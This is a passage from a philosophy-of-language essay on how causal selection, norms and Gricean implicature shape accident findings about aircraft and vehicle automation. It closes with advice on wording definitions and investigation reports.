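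In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee call this kind of concept egalitarian. It treats a laptop's electricity supply as no less a cause of an email being sent than the person who pressed "send".

Lewis knew that people often pick out one cause and call it "the" cause. They may choose it because it was abnormal, was under human control, or is what they want to talk about. He called this "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about its principles.

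His analysis still allows a pragmatic account, in which people's purposes, rather than the meaning of "cause", explain which cause they name. Grice's maxims could provide the details. Someone who asks an investigator for the cause of a crash wants information that serves some purpose. An investigator who names only the crew's late reaction implicates that it matters more for that purpose than the other causes do. The investigator could cancel this implicature by adding that the design contributed at least as much.

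Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that judgments about particular causes are useful because they select only some of the events an outcome depended on. Someone who knows how each event depended on the others can already predict what would have happened if any had been different. Calling a few of them causes adds useful information if it identifies the ones worth changing. For example, a student who failed a test would not have failed if a lion had eaten her teacher, but she will learn more by thinking about how much she drank the night before.

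They argue that people make this selection partly by looking for violations of norms. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when she needs to take an important message. Either of them could have prevented the problem by not taking a pen. Participants agreed that the professor caused it (an average rating of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) but disagreed that the assistant did.

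The pragmatic account could explain the result by saying that participants rejected a true statement about the assistant because it seemed to blame her. On Hitchcock and Knobe's account, the rule about pens influences whether people judge her to be a cause in the first place. Researchers could use cancellation to help separate these explanations, by asking whether people accept the sentence "The assistant caused the problem, although she did nothing wrong." If most did, this would favour the pragmatic account.

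Norms may also explain why "performed as designed" is an effective defence. People judge pilots against procedures and machines against how they are supposed to work. If a machine worked as intended, attention moves to whoever broke a rule. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 departed from the procedure, so attention would move to them, even though the design of MCAS also needed to change.

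Hitchcock and Knobe claim only that ordinary judgments tend to identify suitable things to change, so one exception does not refute them, but it gives investigators a reason not to rely on those judgments. Designers can break norms too, for example by letting a powerful system depend on a single sensor, but readers will consider this only if someone mentions it.

Hitchcock and Knobe compare their rule with one proposed by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, under which whoever could have avoided a harm at the lowest cost is the one who caused it. For the Key Largo crash, this would probably be George McGee, who only had to look up. For all crashes involving distracted Tesla drivers, it might be the company, which could restrict Autopilot on many cars at once. The answer therefore depends on whether one asks about a single crash or a whole class of crashes.

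### When readers cannot rely on context

Grice's method assumes that people are cooperating, but people arguing about an accident are often opponents. The encyclopedia's entry on implicature gives the example of a prosecutor who asks a defendant whether he was in a bank on the day of a robbery. The defendant answers, "I took my mother to the hospital that day," hoping the jury will conclude he was somewhere else. The prosecutor has no reason to think he is being helpful, but the suggestion is still clear. Courts usually require witnesses to answer directly, which makes it harder to mislead people this way. A lawyer who hears that the automation "performed as designed" should likewise ask whether the design was safe.

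Speakers can also try to deny an implicature afterwards. A company that said its system met the specification might later insist it never called the design safe. The encyclopedia's entry on defaults describes a continuing debate about when such denials are credible and how far speakers are accountable for what listeners conclude.

Grice assumes that the speaker and listener share the relevant background and know that they do. People who code accident reports usually want to understand them correctly but may lack that background. Someone coding a thousand incident records may see a tick next to "automation failure" without knowing what the pilot counted as a failure. One pilot may have meant an autopilot that stopped working, and another a mode change that surprised her. Coders could copy these ticks with perfect agreement, and the total would still combine different kinds of event.

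Missing information causes a similar problem. The linguist Stephen Levinson proposes that listeners follow the rule "What isn't said, isn't", which is often reasonable in conversation. In a database, however, an empty box for crew error could mean that the crew made no errors or that nobody checked.

Different disciplines also share less background than Chiou shares with Skraaning and Jamieson, so engineers and lawyers should not rely on context to work out what "failure" means. Even in the exchange over the taxonomy, specialists writing for the same journal misunderstood each other over the word "mode". According to Skraaning and Jamieson, Caldwell criticised them for using it without adopting failure modes and effects analysis, the engineering method he recommends. They reply that they had used the word informally, as people in human factors do.

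Some disputes also continue after the people involved understand each other, as the dispute over the stuck valve did. Grice's theory can explain how a reader recognises which definition a writer is using, but it does not determine which events the definition should include.

### Sceptics about Grice and about arguing over words

Wayne Davis, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature, argues that Grice's method produces too many implicatures. According to the method, a listener should infer from "Some athletes smoke" that not all of them do, because a cooperative speaker would otherwise have made the stronger statement. "Several athletes smoke" is also stronger, so the listener should infer that it is false too, but people who say "some" rarely if ever mean to deny it. The method therefore cannot fully explain why "some" implies "not all".

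The derivation for "performed as designed" has this weakness too. One could equally argue that the spokesperson implicates that they don't know whether the design was safe, like the person who could say only that the friend lived in the South of France. An engineer who has only checked the software against its specification might mean that. The reporter's interpretation may seem right mainly because companies often use the phrase to deny fault.

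Davis would explain the interpretation by this kind of common practice. He argues that many implicatures are conventions, which people learn from other speakers much as they learn vocabulary. Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone also give convention a larger role than Grice did. They doubt that every metaphor has a definite implicature, and think that some only prompt listeners to imagine what the speaker might have meant. A headline about an autopilot that "fought" its pilots could be a metaphor of this kind. It might mean that the autopilot opposed their commands or that they could not switch it off, and readers cannot be sure which.

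This dispute makes little difference to the advice for investigators, who should expect readers to take "performed as designed" to mean "not at fault", whether by reasoning or by habit. But the critics are right that a plausible derivation is not evidence of what readers actually infer. Researchers could test this by giving people the same accident summary in different wordings and asking how much they blame the manufacturer, the crew and the airline. If Grice is right, changing "performed as designed" to "met its specification" should barely affect their answers, while adding that the design was unsafe should affect them a lot.

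On debates of this kind, Skraaning and Jamieson describe themselves as "short of patience for language games that distract from the empirical objective", and they quote a saying that people can control what they say but not how others interpret it. They are right that analyzing a phrase cannot show how a crew will cope with a failure.

However, they also want their field's terms to be more precise. They complain, for instance, that readers cannot tell whether being out of the loop causes poor situation awareness, results from it or is the same thing. Until researchers settle this, they will not know what an experiment on either one has measured. Writers can also anticipate common misreadings, even if they cannot prevent them all, as Skraaning and Jamieson did when they reworded parts of their taxonomy.

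### Writing definitions and accident findings

Chiou tolerates several definitions of automation failure, which is reasonable for research articles if each author says which one applies. Calling a definition "narrow" or "broad" is not enough, since the narrow definition led to two answers about the stuck valve. Authors should therefore specify the system boundary, the standard and who judges whether the system met it. They should also include a borderline case and say whether it counts as a failure.

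An experiment or a database needs one fixed definition for each label, because people who use the results later cannot ask what the original author meant. Organisations that pool their records could keep their own definitions if they added a field naming the standard they used. If labels could overlap, they could also record more than one label for the same event. The form should also distinguish "no" from "not investigated".

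Writers can check accident findings by asking what a reader would conclude from a sentence alone, and adding a fact that prevents any wrong conclusion. The table gives invented examples.

| Finding | What readers may wrongly conclude | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| The autothrottle performed as designed. | The autothrottle was not at fault. | The autothrottle performed as designed, but the design allowed one false height reading to close the throttles. |
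| This was an automation failure. | The software malfunctioned. | A sensor gave a false reading, and the software acted on it as its designers intended. |
| The cause was the driver's inattention. | The company's decisions did not matter. | The driver was not watching the road, and the company had removed safeguards against this. |
| There was no evidence of crew error. | Investigators examined the crew's actions and found no mistakes. | Investigators did not have enough data to assess the crew's actions. |

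Extra detail can also mislead. Grice notes that listeners may look for a point in information they did not need. If a finding includes a pilot's age, for example, readers may assume that age contributed to the crash. Investigators should leave out details that did not matter, or say that they did not.

Clarifications also have to appear in the sentence that states the headline finding, because many readers will see only that sentence, as with the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash.
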